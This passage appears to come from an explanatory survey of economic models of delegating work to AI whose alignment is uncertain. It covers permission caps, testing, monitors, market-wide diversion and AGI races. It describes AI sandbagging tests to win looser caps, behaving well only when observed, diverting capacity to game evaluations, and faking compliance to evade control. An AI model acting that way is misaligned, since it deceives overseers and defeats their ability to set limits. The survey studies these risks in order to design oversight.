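According to Chaigneau and Sahuguet, the firm should go back to an agent that shares its preferences in several cases, such as when the agent knows nothing useful that the firm doesn't, when both measures are worthless, or when both measure the real results perfectly. The firm also has no use for a biased agent if one of its measures shows how the agent divided the resource.

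That last condition could matter for AI, because a firm can log an AI's work more cheaply than it can watch a manager. If the log showed how much effort went into correctness and how much into clarity, the firm could directly reward the AI for how it divided its effort. But many edits affect both, which makes the effort hard to separate.

The evidence from human firms is only suggestive. Some companies promise to pursue environmental and social goals but pay their executives almost entirely for financial results. In the model, this pay scheme makes sense if the executives already care about the other goals. Another researcher, Walker, calls such promises window dressing. We can't tell from pay records alone which explanation is right, because they don't record what the executives care about.

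An employer usually gets an agent with suitable preferences by hiring one. In a January 2026 version of the paper, Chaigneau and Sahuguet add that an organisation can also train people to adopt its culture. An AI developer has much more power to shape an agent's preferences through training. When developers train a model with a penalty for departing from a reference model, the reference model's habits correspond to t. A developer could first train the reference model to take more care over clarity than the firm wants, and then reward test scores.

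The argument for a biased agent may be stronger for AI than for managers. A manager who dislikes the chosen split is really worse off, and the firm has to compensate for that. An AI's training penalty is artificial, so the developer can leave it out of welfare. With the same numbers, leaving it out raises the ideal bias from 0.2 to 0.8, and this bias increases the contribution of rewards by 35% instead of 9%. A bias of 0.8 would put the AI's preferred share below zero, so these figures show only the direction of the change.

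However, the ideal bias depends on the job and the measures. If the reviewers became as reliable as the tests, the best preferred share would return to 0.5 and the old bias would do harm. In the paper's market model, the firms with the worst measures hire the most biased managers. A supplier that sells one AI to many firms can't match its bias to each firm in this way. In one example, a shift in the pool of managers towards social and environmental goals left 71% of firms worse off and lowered total welfare by 3.45%, because most firms ended up with a manager whose preferences were further from their own.

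Adding a deliberate bias when adapting an AI to a particular job is therefore safer than building it into a general-purpose model.

### An agent that is less sure than the principal

In the last of these results, the principal and the agent want the same thing but hold different beliefs. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) shows that when the agent needs effort to gather information before it acts, a principal who leans towards one action does better with an agent that leans the same way but less strongly.

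Suppose the coding firm has an AI that approves or holds back each finished module. A correct verdict is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The AI can inspect a module first, but this reduces its payoff in proportion to how much it learns. The firm believes that 90% of modules are sound. If the AI believes this too, it expects that an inspection will rarely change its verdict, so it has little reason to look closely.

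If μ is the principal's belief that a module is sound, the best belief for the agent is:

√μ / (√μ + √(1 − μ))

If the firm's belief is 90%, this gives 75%, whatever the cost of inspection. The next table shows how often the AI reaches the right verdict if that belief is correct. Inspection costs 0.62 per unit of information (about 1.44 bits) in the first case and 0.33 in the second.

| AI's belief that a module is sound | Correct verdicts, costly inspection | Correct verdicts, cheaper inspection |
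|---|---|---|
| 90% (same as the firm) | 90.0% | 95.2% |
| 75% | 91.7% | 97.2% |
| 50% | 83.3% | 95.2% |

When inspection is costly, the AI that shares the firm's belief approves every module, including the faulty ones. The AI that believes a module has a 75% chance of being sound catches 42% of the faulty modules and still approves 97% of the sound ones. The AI that considers sound and faulty equally likely catches 83% of the faulty modules, but it also holds back 17% of the sound ones, which are far more common.

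The principal always gains from some small disagreement of this kind. With more than two options, the best agent considers at least as many of them as an agent that shares the principal's belief. According to Ilinov and colleagues, the results also hold when the agent only gives advice and the principal decides.

The result depends on who pays for the inspection. In the model, the agent bears the cost and the principal ignores it. If the firm pays for the AI's compute and counts that cost in full, an AI with the firm's belief already inspects as much as the firm wants, so giving it a different belief could only make the outcome worse for the firm.

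The argument does apply if the AI's supplier charges a flat fee and pays for the compute, because the supplier then has a reason to make the AI inspect too little. It also applies if training penalises long reasoning by more than the reasoning costs.

Even then, a developer has simpler tools than an employer, because reward in training costs nothing. If the developer multiplies the reward for a correct verdict by 1.86, an AI that shares the firm's belief behaves as if the cost of inspection had fallen from the higher value to the lower one. It then gets 95.2% of verdicts right, a larger improvement than the best change of belief would bring. To do this, the developer must know which verdicts were correct, at least during training.

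If the developer can't check the verdicts, it can add a small bonus for holding a module back. In the two-option model, the right bonus makes an AI that assigns a probability of 90% behave just like one that assigns 75%. The bonus also leaves the AI's probability estimates accurate, which matters if the firm uses them for anything else.

The result suggests that a firm that is nearly sure its code is sound should not train its inspector to be equally sure. It does not support giving an AI goals that differ from the principal's, because the principal and the agent have the same goal throughout.

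## Contracts when the AI's alignment is unknown

The rules for choosing a reward, a cap on activity or an investment all require a value for s, but a firm that rents an AI may have only a rough idea of what training taught the AI to pursue. Inspecting finished work helps, but it doesn't show what the AI would do on the next job. The firm therefore has to decide how much freedom to give the AI before it knows how the AI will use it.

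### A model of unknown bias

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) describes misalignment as a bias in a single choice. Let θ, which was an angle in earlier sections, now be the state of the world. The AI observes θ and then chooses an action, a. The payoffs are:

human: −(a − θ)²

AI: −(a − θ − b)²

For the coding firm, θ might be how much of a program a job requires the AI to rewrite, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The firm wants the AI to rewrite exactly that much. An AI with a bias of b prefers to rewrite θ + b, so if nothing restrains it, it rewrites too much on every job and the firm loses b² each time. The firm can see how much the AI rewrote but not how much the job required. It also doesn't know b, except that b is never negative.

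### Why limits replace payment

If the firm knew b and could set the AI's reward, it could remove the bias completely. It would charge the AI 2b for each unit of a, which changes the AI's payoff to:

−(a − θ − b)² − 2ba = −(a − θ)² − b² − 2bθ

The last two terms don't depend on a, so the AI does best by choosing a = θ.

A firm that deploys a finished model usually can't impose this charge, because it controls the AI's permissions but not its training reward. Even a developer that can still set rewards doesn't know how large the charge should be, because that depends on the AI's bias, b. Asking the AI doesn't help, since a biased AI could report a bias of zero to avoid the charge.

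Bergemann and colleagues therefore study limits on permitted actions. The firm sets a cap, ā, and the AI may take any action up to it. Formally, this is still a reward scheme, with an infinite penalty for any action above the cap.

Suppose first that the firm knows the AI's bias, b. Raising the cap ā slightly helps on jobs that require more than ā, with a total benefit proportional to (1 − ā)². It hurts on jobs that require a little less than ā, where the AI was already doing too much, with a total harm proportional to b². The benefit and harm are equal at ā = 1 − b, which is the best cap. With a bias of 0.3, the cap should be 0.7, which cuts the average loss from 0.09 with no cap to 0.054.

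A cap is a less precise tool than a reward. Suppose b averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A charge based on the average bias would leave a loss of 0.01, which is the variance of b, while the best cap leaves 0.033. So a developer that can still train the model should correct the average bias during training and leave caps to those who come later and can't train it.

### Using tests to set the limit

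AI developers test their models before release and tie the conditions of release to the results. Bergemann and colleagues quote such policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If a low score brings looser conditions, a capable AI can gain by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The paper cites experiments in which models underperformed after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. An AI may also behave better under testing without planning to, because if developers retrain every model they catch misbehaving, the models that remain will tend to be those that misbehave only when nobody is checking.

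An AI can deliberately fail a test, but it can't pass one that is beyond its ability. Whether testing helps depends on how this asymmetry interacts with the relationship between the AI's capability and its bias.

Suppose the firm's AI is equally likely to be weak, able to rewrite at most 0.8 of a program, or strong, able to rewrite all of it. One type has a bias of 0.1 and the other 0.4, so their ideal caps would be 0.9 and 0.6 if capability didn't matter.

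If the strong AI is the less biased one, the firm can offer a cap of 0.6 after a low score and 0.9 after a high one. The strong AI gains by showing what it can do, and the weak AI can't imitate it. The firm does as well as if it had known from the start which AI it had. Its average loss is 0.042, compared with 0.047 under the best single cap.

If the strong AI is the more biased one, the firm would like to let the weak AI do all it can, up to 0.8, and hold the strong AI to 0.6. But then the strong AI would fail the test on purpose to get the looser cap. A workable cap can't fall as the test score rises, and the firm wants one that does. The best it can do is give both AIs the same cap, about 0.71, which makes the test worthless.

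Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of capabilities. When bias first rises with capability and then falls, the best policy puts a middle range of AIs under one cap and relaxes it only for those that prove they are more capable. Bergemann and colleagues consider only caps, which are not always the best set of permissions but came close to the best in their simulations.

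So strict conditions for high scorers encourage sandbagging in the very case where such conditions seem most necessary. It is still unclear which case applies, and the gpt-oss and Qwen results on rule-breaking pointed in opposite directions. The theory also assumes that a firm that knows an AI's capability knows its bias too, but two equally capable AIs could have been trained towards quite different goals. However, developers may find ways to make sandbagging harder. The paper mentions that adding a small amount of noise to a model can bring out abilities it was hiding.

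### Low average bias or certainty about bias

Now suppose that every AI is fully capable and the firm knows only that b has an average of b̄ and a variance of σ². With no cap, the average loss is b̄² + σ². To find the best cap, the firm balances the same benefit as before, (1 − ā)², against the average harm, which is the average of b²:

ā* = 1 − √(b̄² + σ²)

Putting this back into the loss, and writing E[b³] for the average of b³, gives:

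L* = (b̄² + σ²) − ⅔(b̄² + σ²)^(3/2) − ⅔E[b³]

Both formulas hold as long as the bias never exceeds the cap. Bergemann and colleagues also prove that the firm gains nothing by offering the AI a choice of permissions. A more biased AI would pick looser permissions.

They describe low bias and certainty as "substitutes in the instrument but complements in value". The instrument is the cap, which depends only on b̄² + σ², the squared average bias plus the variance. A firm should therefore set the same cap for a predictable AI with a larger bias as for an unpredictable one with a smaller average bias, if this sum is the same for both. For example, the cap should be 0.7 both for an AI with a known bias of 0.3 and for one that is equally likely to have a bias of 0.06 or 0.42.

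With a cap, however, the firm does better with the unpredictable AI. Either AI would cost the firm 0.09 without a cap. With it, the predictable AI costs 0.054 and the unpredictable one 0.047. The cap prevents much of the damage if the unpredictable AI turns out to be badly biased, and the firm keeps most of the benefit if that AI turns out to be nearly unbiased.

The second half of the phrase is about how much each improvement is worth. If the bias is as likely to fall above its average as the same distance below it, then:

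∂L*/∂σ² = ā* − 2b̄

This expression is how much the firm saves per unit reduction in variance. It gets smaller as the average bias rises, so certainty is worth more when the AI is well aligned. A well-aligned AI has a loose cap, which leaves more room for surprises. When the average bias is above about a third, the expression can be negative, in which case the firm would prefer a less predictable AI.

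Bergemann and colleagues call a low variance "interpretability", after research that tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal workings. But their formula compares two training methods, one of which produces AIs with more predictable biases than the other. Finding out the bias of an AI that already exists is different, because the firm can then set the right cap for that AI. Their formulas also give the value of doing this:

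⅔(E[b³] − (b̄² + σ²)^(3/2))

The table compares the two for an AI whose bias is equally likely to be 0.1 above or 0.1 below its average.

| Average bias | Loss under the best single cap | Saved if the bias always equalled the average | Saved if the firm learned the bias first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0154 | 0.0068 | 0.0008 |
| 0.2 | 0.0332 | 0.0039 | 0.0019 |
| 0.4 | 0.0726 | −0.0021 | 0.0039 |

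Learning an AI's bias never makes the firm worse off, because the firm can ignore what it learns. This information is worth more when the average bias is high, since a nearly unbiased AI seldom reaches its cap and setting the cap precisely makes little difference. Finding out the bias and lowering it are therefore substitutes, and a firm with a badly biased AI has good reason to pay to find out the bias. Predictable training and low average bias are complements, so a developer whose models are nearly unbiased gains more from making them consistent.

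The possibility of a cap also changes how a developer should train the AI. In one of the paper's examples, the developer can lower the average bias only by making the bias less predictable. If users will give the AI a free hand, the developer should choose an average bias of about 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.11. If users will set the best cap, the developer should choose a lower average of about 0.28 and accept a higher standard deviation of 0.20.

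### When a weaker AI knows the bias

A firm that can't judge a strong AI's bias may have a weaker AI that can, for instance by reading the notes the strong AI writes as it reasons. This monitor may have a bias of its own, w. If the monitor sets the strong AI's rewards, the strong AI will act on the monitor's bias, and the firm will lose w² whatever the strong AI's original bias. Suppose w is 0.1, and the strong AI has a bias of 0.3 with probability p and otherwise none. The firm loses 0.01 if it lets the monitor set the rewards and 0.09p on average if it leaves the strong AI alone, so using the monitor is better if p is above 11%.

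Bergemann and colleagues show that the firm can do even better by restricting the monitor to a menu of reward schedules. Each schedule cancels one possible bias and rewards two extreme actions enough that the strong AI will sometimes take one of them if the monitor has picked the wrong schedule. Those actions are so bad for the monitor that it always picks the right schedule, and the firm loses nothing. The firm only needs to know an upper limit on the monitor's bias to design the menu.

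This result depends on the monitor never making a mistake. To keep the monitor honest, the firm makes it possible for the strong AI to take an extreme action, which could be disastrous. If the monitor misjudged the strong AI's bias by just 0.05, the strong AI would take such an action on 5% of jobs.

### Weighing the best case against the worst

Assigning a probability to each possible bias is hard if the AI might be hiding a hostile aim. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) don't use probabilities of alignment. They assume that the AI either maximises or minimises the principal's payoff, and that the principal puts weight η on the worst case and 1 − η on the best.

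In a version of their example, a hospital is considering a risky treatment for 90 patients. The treatment would help 40 and harm 50, and the hospital counts each success as 1 and each failure as −1. If the hospital can't tell which patients it would help, it should treat nobody. An AI may be able to tell. The hospital fixes the number of patients to treat, which is easy to check, and the AI decides which ones.

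If the AI has unlimited information and the hospital tells it to treat 40 patients, an aligned AI picks 40 who will benefit and a misaligned one picks 40 whom the treatment will harm, so the result is either 40 or −40. If the number is 20, the result is either 20 or −20. Fudenberg and Liang prove that, for any group of patients, raising the best-case gain by one unit raises the worst-case loss by one unit. A hospital that puts more than half of the weight on the worst case should therefore not use the AI. Fixing the number still has some value, because otherwise a misaligned AI could treat all 50 patients whom the treatment harms.

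Restricting the AI's information can improve the exchange rate between best-case gain and worst-case loss. Suppose a marker shows the AI which 15 patients are certain to benefit. A third of the other 75 would also benefit, but the AI can't tell which. The hospital tells it to treat 15 patients. An aligned AI picks the 15 with the marker and scores 15. The worst a misaligned AI can do is pick 15 of the others, of whom on average 5 benefit and 10 don't, for a score of −5. The hospital now gains three units in the best case for each unit it risks in the worst.

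With η at ⅝, this arrangement has a weighted value of 2.5, compared with 0 for treating nobody and −10 for letting an AI with unlimited information treat 40 patients. Fudenberg and Liang show that the restricted version is the best possible at this value of η.

The restriction lets the AI have information that shows who will certainly benefit from treatment, but not who will certainly be harmed. The hospital's default is to treat nobody, so an aligned AI is useful for finding exceptions worth treating. Knowing exactly whom treatment would harm adds little to that, but it would let a misaligned AI select those patients for treatment. In a group where treatment usually helps, the default is to treat everyone, so the restriction reverses.

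A principal with several groups should rely on the AI first where the baseline success rate is closest to one half. In another example, three age groups have success rates of 44%, 70% and 10%. As the hospital becomes more cautious, it withdraws the AI from the 10% group first, then the 70% group, and finally the 44% group. This is because restricting the AI's information can never raise the success rate of the worst identifiable patients above the group's average, so in the 10% group a misaligned AI will do serious harm however little it knows. If a failure is worse than a success is good, the cut-off is no longer one half, but the principle is similar.

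This is difficult to apply because the hospital has to know how informative its data could be without knowing what they show. Fudenberg and Liang leave open how to derive such bounds from a real set of variables. The idea is easier to apply to an AI that sorts patients than to one that writes code. A coding AI needs information about which parts of a program are fragile so that it can leave them alone, but a misaligned one could use the same information to break them.

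### Delegating everything and delegating one kind of work

Herrmann and colleagues return to probabilities, but they let the principal be unsure about the agent's beliefs as well as its values. They prove, with a short argument, that delegating every decision requires almost perfect alignment.

Suppose the principal thinks the agent might be of a kind that would choose option B where the principal, knowing the agent's kind, would choose A. One can then construct a decision in which A and B lead to different outcomes only if the agent is of that kind. In that case the agent picks B, and the principal would have done better deciding alone. A single disagreement of this sort is therefore enough to make the principal unwilling to delegate every decision. To be trusted with every decision, the agent must share all of the principal's strict preferences, once the principal has taken into account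 what the agent's own views reveal. The two must also broadly agree about which events are more likely than others.

The proof by Herrmann and colleagues works only if the possible decisions include the one constructed to expose the disagreement. Otherwise, disagreement can be harmless. Suppose an agent always puts the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%, and the principal knows that it always rains when the agent says 60% and never when it says 40%. The principal has no other information and, without the agent's forecast, would put the chance at 50%. A bet costs between nothing and $1 and pays $1 if it rains. Whatever the price, the principal does at least as well by letting the agent decide as by deciding without the forecast. At 90 cents, the agent will turn down a bet that the principal, on hearing "60%", would want to take. The principal should still delegate every bet, even though they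 disagree about some of them.

For one kind of work, then, the principal can just compare averages. An example in the paper shows how an agent's reach, the range of opportunities open to it, can outweigh its misalignment. Applied to the coding firm, the example has five kinds of job, and the possible profits from each are equally likely.

| Job | Possible profits | Average | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
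| A | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Both AIs |
| B | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both AIs |
| C | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Both AIs |
| D | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Capable AI only |
| E | 5 | 5 | Capable AI only |

The firm can use a limited AI that shares its goal exactly or a capable one that may not. Each kind of job that an AI can do is offered equally often, and the AI accepts or declines each offer. The limited AI declines C and earns an average of 0.67 per offer. A capable AI with the firm's goal would earn 1.90. Herrmann and colleagues model mild misalignment as a fee that the capable AI charges. If the fee is 1 per offer, the firm keeps 0.90, which is more than it earns with the limited AI.

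A larger misalignment can also be tolerable. Suppose the capable AI overvalues every job by 2. It then accepts C as well, and the firm earns 1.57, still more than twice what it earns with the limited AI. Only a hostile AI would do worse than the limited one. It would accept C, decline A, D and E, and lose the firm 0.33 per offer.

If the firm doesn't know whether the capable AI is perfectly aligned or hostile, it should use the capable AI as long as the chance of hostility is below 55%. Forbidding job C raises this threshold to 65%. An aligned AI loses nothing from the restriction, and a hostile one can no longer lose the firm money on average.

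Those thresholds are high because even the worst job is not very bad. Suppose the capable AI could also take a sixth kind of job, which loses 50 on average. An aligned AI would always decline it, but if the firm does not restrict which jobs the AI may accept, adding this job lowers the threshold from 55% to 9%. An AI's greater reach can justify using it despite doubts about its alignment, but only if the firm has considered the worst jobs it could take as well as the best.

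### What each approach assumes

| | What the principal knows about alignment | How it treats the worst case | What it fixes in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergemann and colleagues | The probability of each bias | As one possibility to average in | How permissions depend on test results |
| Fudenberg and Liang | Only that the AI is fully aligned or fully hostile | With a weight of its own, η | The AI's information and the number of people to treat |
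| Herrmann and colleagues | Probabilities for the agent's beliefs, values and opportunities | As one possibility to average in | Only whether to delegate |

The weight η works much like a probability that the AI is hostile. In the job example, a firm with η at ⅝ would reject the capable AI for the same reason as a firm that thought it 62.5% likely to be hostile. But in Fudenberg and Liang's model, the worst case also assumes that the unknown facts about the patients are as unfavourable as possible. The weight therefore covers both a hostile AI and unfavourable facts, and they suggest separating the two in future work. They also leave out partially aligned AIs, such as one that rewrites too much code. Partial alignment probably describes most current AI systems better than full alignment or hostility does.

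For faults like that one, a firm can collect data and estimate an average and a variance, so the approach by Bergemann and colleagues fits well. It fits badly if the main worry is a rare and hostile AI that behaves normally under observation, because the firm has no data for estimating how likely such an AI is. Weighing the extremes makes more sense in that case, although the choice of η then reflects how cautious the firm is, and no evidence can show it to be wrong.

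Commitment matters most when permissions depend on tests. Suppose a firm promises the same cap of 0.71 whatever the score, and the AI then reveals that it is strong and heavily biased. The firm would now like to tighten the cap to 0.6. If AIs expect the firm to tighten it, they have a reason to hide their ability again. When stronger AIs are less biased, the promise is easy to keep, because the firm still wants the promised cap after seeing the score.

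All of these models involve a single decision, but a firm that uses an AI for months can learn as it goes. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who is unsure how the agent thinks the world works, rather than what the agent wants. The principal offers a series of contracts and updates its view of the agent based on the agent's responses. Herrmann and colleagues treat repeated delegation similarly in the longer version of their paper, as a choice between two options whose average payoffs the principal discovers by trying them. They warn that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise, since one trial could be ruinous. A good record is also weaker evidence if the AI can tell that its behaviour now will determine its permissions later, because even a misaligned AI then has reason to behave well.

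## Why private and social choices differ

So far, welfare has meant the principal's welfare, and the principal has borne all the harm its AI does. Suppose instead that the coding firm bears only a quarter of the harm, and the rest falls on its customers and on other companies that use its code. In the illustrative model with k = 10, s = 0.1 and m = 4, the firm then sets β as if m were 1. Its AI does two and a half times as much as it would if the firm bore all the harm, and the firm's own welfare is 4.5. Others suffer harm of 6.75, so society is 2.25 worse off than if the firm had no AI. If the firm had borne all the harm, society would have gained 1.8.

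The firm also spends too little on alignment. It would pay at most 1.2 times as much for a 1% cut in s as for a 1% cut in c. This ratio would be as high as 4.6 for a firm that bore all the harm.

In this example, the firm would choose correctly if it had to pay for the damage it caused. The problem is harder when firms affect each other through wages, prices and shared risks.

### An AI that divides its capacity

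*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, by Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements, models an economy of small firms that use AI. Each firm has computing capacity A. Its AI puts an amount a into useful work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorised task, such as passing evaluations without building the software the firm wants. The owner then hires people to work alongside the useful part of the AI. Finally, an event such as a failure of systems that many firms share may destroy part of everyone's income.

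The AI chooses b to maximise:

zΠ(a) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

Here Π(a) is the firm's profit before any common loss, and z is the share of it that the firm expects to keep. The second term is the proxy score. The AI gives it a weight of ψ, and b₀ determines how quickly further diversion stops adding to it. If the AI diverts anything, it stops where the last unit of capacity is worth the same in both uses:

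z × Π′(a) = ψ / (b₀ + b)

Π′(a) is the extra profit from one more unit of useful work. The market can restrain the AI only if the AI cares about profit, because an AI that cared only about its score would divert everything to raising it. Pinter suggests that an AI might value profit because the firm's revenue pays for its computing.

### How wages restrain diversion and shared risk weakens the restraint

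Suppose AIs across the economy divert more. Engineers are less productive with less useful AI work to build on, so firms want fewer of them at the old wage. The number of engineers is fixed, so wages fall until firms employ them all. Total profit falls too, but each remaining unit of useful AI work now earns more, because it is scarcer and the labour that goes with it is cheaper. The AI therefore gives up more profit with each further unit it diverts.

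The risk of a common loss works in the opposite direction. In the model, the loss becomes more likely as AIs divert more capacity in total. It would reduce profits but not the AI's score, just as a coding AI keeps its credit for a passed test even if the software later earns nothing. When the loss seems likely, useful work is worth less to the AI than the score. No single AI is large enough to change the risk, so each takes it as given.

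The table shows three outcomes from an example in which the common loss would destroy 99% of income. The firms, capacity (A = 1) and AI objective are the same in all three.

| Capacity diverted | Output before any loss | Chance of the loss | Extra profit from useful work | Extra profit the firm expects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.99 | 14% | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 35% | 0.92 | 83% | 0.28 | 0.05 |
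| 87% | 0.66 | 99% | 1.05 | 0.02 |

Between the first row and the last, the extra profit from useful work rises fivefold. Because useful work is scarcer, this profit would have risen about fourfold even at unchanged wages, and the fall in wages adds the rest. But the share of profit that firms expect to keep falls from 86% to 2%, which more than cancels the rise.

All three outcomes are equilibria, because the AIs' choices produce the risk they expected. The middle one is unstable. If AIs expect slightly more than 35% diversion, they divert more than they expected, and if they keep revising their expectations they end up at the bad stable outcome, 87%. If they expect slightly less, they end up at the good stable outcome, 3%.

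The number of equilibria depends on ψ, which is 0.023 in the table. Below about 0.017, the AIs divert nothing, although their objective is still misaligned. Above about 0.027, only a high-diversion outcome remains. A small increase in misalignment could therefore make diversion jump. The bad equilibrium also requires the AI's score to be safer than the firm's profit. If the common loss reduced both by the same proportion, the risk would not affect the AI's choice, and there would be only one equilibrium.

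In the model, as AI takes over tasks from people, wages restrain diversion less, but useful AI work also becomes more valuable. In Pinter's example, when labour's share of income falls from 65% to 55%, diversion falls from 11.4% to 6.6% of capacity and wages fall by 11%. Concentrating control of many firms' AIs in one supplier could either increase or reduce diversion. The supplier would take into account that diversion lowers its clients' wage bills, which encourages diversion, but also that it endangers all their profits, which discourages it.

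### Three reasons firms buy too much capacity

Each owner first decides how much AI capacity to install. The owner correctly predicts what the firm's own AI will do, but takes wages and the common risk as given. Pinter divides the resulting gap between the private and social returns into three parts.

The price gap arises because all firms hire from the same pool of workers. When they all add AI capacity, wages rise, useful AI work earns less, and the AIs divert more of the new capacity than any owner expected. The higher wages only move money from owners to workers, so the loss to society comes from the extra diversion.

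The incentive gap arises because this diversion makes a shared loss more likely, which makes useful work less attractive to every AI in the economy. The direct-risk gap is the greater chance that people will lose part of their income.

In an example where the loss would destroy half of income, owners install capacity until the last unit's benefit to them equals its cost, which is 0.200 in units of household welfare. Its benefit to society is only 0.141. The direct-risk gap accounts for about three-quarters of the difference, the price gap for a fifth and the incentive gap for the rest. Welfare would be highest if firms installed 14% less capacity.

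This overinvestment result holds at the stable equilibria but reverses at the unstable middle one. If owners commit to hiring before their AIs divide up the capacity, the price gap disappears, but the two risk gaps still make investment excessive. All three gaps would disappear if owners could prevent diversion altogether.

### When one sector buys too little

Pinter then splits the economy into two sectors, which we can call software and consumer devices. Customers want the two together. In the numerical example, the software AIs divert 61% of their capacity and the device AIs only 0.25%, because the device AIs soon run out of ways to raise their score.

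If device firms install more capacity, they produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. The higher price makes useful software work more profitable, so the software AIs move some of their existing capacity back to it. Each extra unit of device capacity reduces total diversion by 0.021 units, even after counting the extra diversion in the device sector. Device firms invest too little because they ignore this benefit, which occurs in other companies. Software firms still invest too much, since each extra unit of their capacity raises total diversion by 0.634 units.

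About 94% of the welfare gain from expanding the device sector comes from the price effect, and only a small part comes from reduced risk. When Pinter recalculated the equilibrium for 27 combinations of proxy weights, expanding that sector raised welfare in 25 of them but reduced total diversion in only 14.

A tax on AI capacity can therefore raise or lower welfare, depending on the sector taxed. In the main example, a small tax on software capacity raises welfare, while a small tax on device capacity lowers it. An equal tax on both raises welfare, because the gain in software exceeds the loss in devices. The net gain is tiny, though, and a tax equal to 10% of the average cost of adding capacity raises welfare by only about as much as a 0.047% rise in consumption would.

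The underinvestment result depends on software and devices being hard to substitute for each other. If customers can easily replace software with devices, software prices rise too little to offset the higher wages, and expanding the device sector no longer draws software AIs back to useful work. In the example, this happens when a 1% change in relative prices shifts relative demand by 3.5% or more. Both sectors then invest too much if their AIs divert any capacity. A regulator would need to know a lot about how industries affect each other before taxing only some of them.

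### Verification across a whole market

Inspecting an AI's work brings each owner a lower return than expected when every firm does it. In Pinter, owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which lowers the weight ψ that the AI puts on its score. If all firms verify more, their AIs do more useful work, which raises demand for engineers and their wages. Higher wages make useful work less profitable, which partly undoes the effect of verification on the AIs.

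If there were no common risk, firms would spend slightly too much on verification, and welfare would rise if they all made a small cut together. With common risk, verification also protects other firms, so more of it may raise or lower welfare.

Moving some spending from AI capacity to verification has a more reliable effect. If the shift is small and total spending stays the same, better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output stays about the same while diversion falls. The common risk then falls too, which encourages more useful work. The shift therefore raises welfare whenever there is some common risk, provided the economy is at a stable equilibrium and owners had already chosen the most profitable mix for themselves. In the numerical example, adding verification without changing capacity would also help, but each unit helps about twice as much if firms pay for it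 by cutting capacity.

### Where the parameter values came from

The examples use invented numbers. To get more plausible ones, Pinter asked versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok for three assessments each of 10,000 imaginary British software firms over one year. The models estimated how much capacity the AIs would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if the AIs diverted 10%, and how much income would remain after such a loss.

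With the language models' central answers, the economic model has a single equilibrium in all twelve cases. The AIs divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, and the chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. But the low diversion comes mostly from the language models' answers themselves. In the economic model, common risk would raise it by at most 0.13 percentage points. The answers also used different definitions of diversion, with some referring to gaming a firm's own tests and others to tampering with shared systems. Two of the 36 proposed scenarios imply common-loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%.

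These answers are guesses. They show what the model implies if diversion is low, but are very weak evidence that it is low. They do not affect the direction of the effects in the theory, but they do affect whether the gaps are large enough to justify a policy.

### Whether competition favours aligned AI

Pinter holds the AI's objective fixed. Over a longer period, competition may also change which objectives are common, because people copy, fund and run some AI systems more than others. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) treats this as natural selection among families of systems that share the same underlying technology. An aligned system spends part of its resources on serving humans, while a self-directed one spends everything on copying itself.

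Alignment is therefore a handicap unless humans reward it. They can give aligned systems extra resources, but they make mistakes and sometimes reward self-directed systems instead. Selection favours full alignment if:

(2 × accuracy − 1) × reward ≥ cost of alignment

The reward and the cost are both fractions of what a self-directed system would normally earn. Suppose alignment costs 10%, and humans reward 90% of aligned systems and 10% of self-directed ones. The reward must then be at least 12.5% to make alignment worthwhile. If humans reward both kinds equally often, no reward is large enough. Aligned AI also makes people richer and better able to support AI in general, but this does not add to the incentive to align, because self-directed systems share the benefit without bearing the cost of alignment.

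Partial alignment can survive even if rewards don't cover its cost. Systems in the same family tend to fail together, and they may need humans to restart them. If humans restart only aligned systems, a family with no aligned systems would disappear at the first such failure. Suppose each cycle of training and deployment has a 2% chance of such a failure, alignment costs 10%, and humans offer no other reward. A family that can't restart itself then grows fastest in the long run if 20% of its behaviour is aligned.

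This protection is fragile. In the same example, selection favours no alignment if human accuracy is below about 86%. Even with perfect accuracy, it favours no alignment once AI systems can restore themselves about a fifth as well as humans can restore them. Growth in the number of AI systems can also remove the incentive for alignment, because they have to share a limited amount of human help.

The humans in the model face a problem like that of Pinter's firms. Checking which systems deserve help takes resources, but everyone benefits from the alignment it encourages. If people who don't check benefit just as much, those who do will gradually die out, and alignment will disappear with them. Checking survives only if it brings a large enough private benefit and enough people already do it. Punishment is a difficult alternative because, when humans judge AI behaviour imperfectly, very harsh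 penalties can make it more profitable for a system to fake compliance or evade control than to comply.

Lo and Zhao present no data, and they assume that behaviour passes from one generation of AI to the next and spreads through reproductive success. Developers can retrain a model whenever they like, so they could correct an unwelcome trend much faster than evolution could. But developers also compete, and one that invests in alignment may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, or fall behind it.

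### Developers who choose between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. In their model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry devotes more to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

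They also find that when the market is large enough, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose AGI has an even chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, and otherwise earns 80 for the firm that builds it. The builder's expected payoff is −10, so a firm with no rivals would stop. But if a rival builds it, the firm faces the same chance of catastrophe and can't earn the 80, so its expected payoff is −50. It would therefore rather win the race than lose it, although all the firms would be better off if nobody raced.

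According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, this could explain why some AI executives call for regulation while investing billions in development. A rule that binds every firm relieves each of the pressure to keep up. A firm that can credibly commit to moving more slowly may also lead its rivals to slow down, and a public project that puts safety first could have a similar effect.

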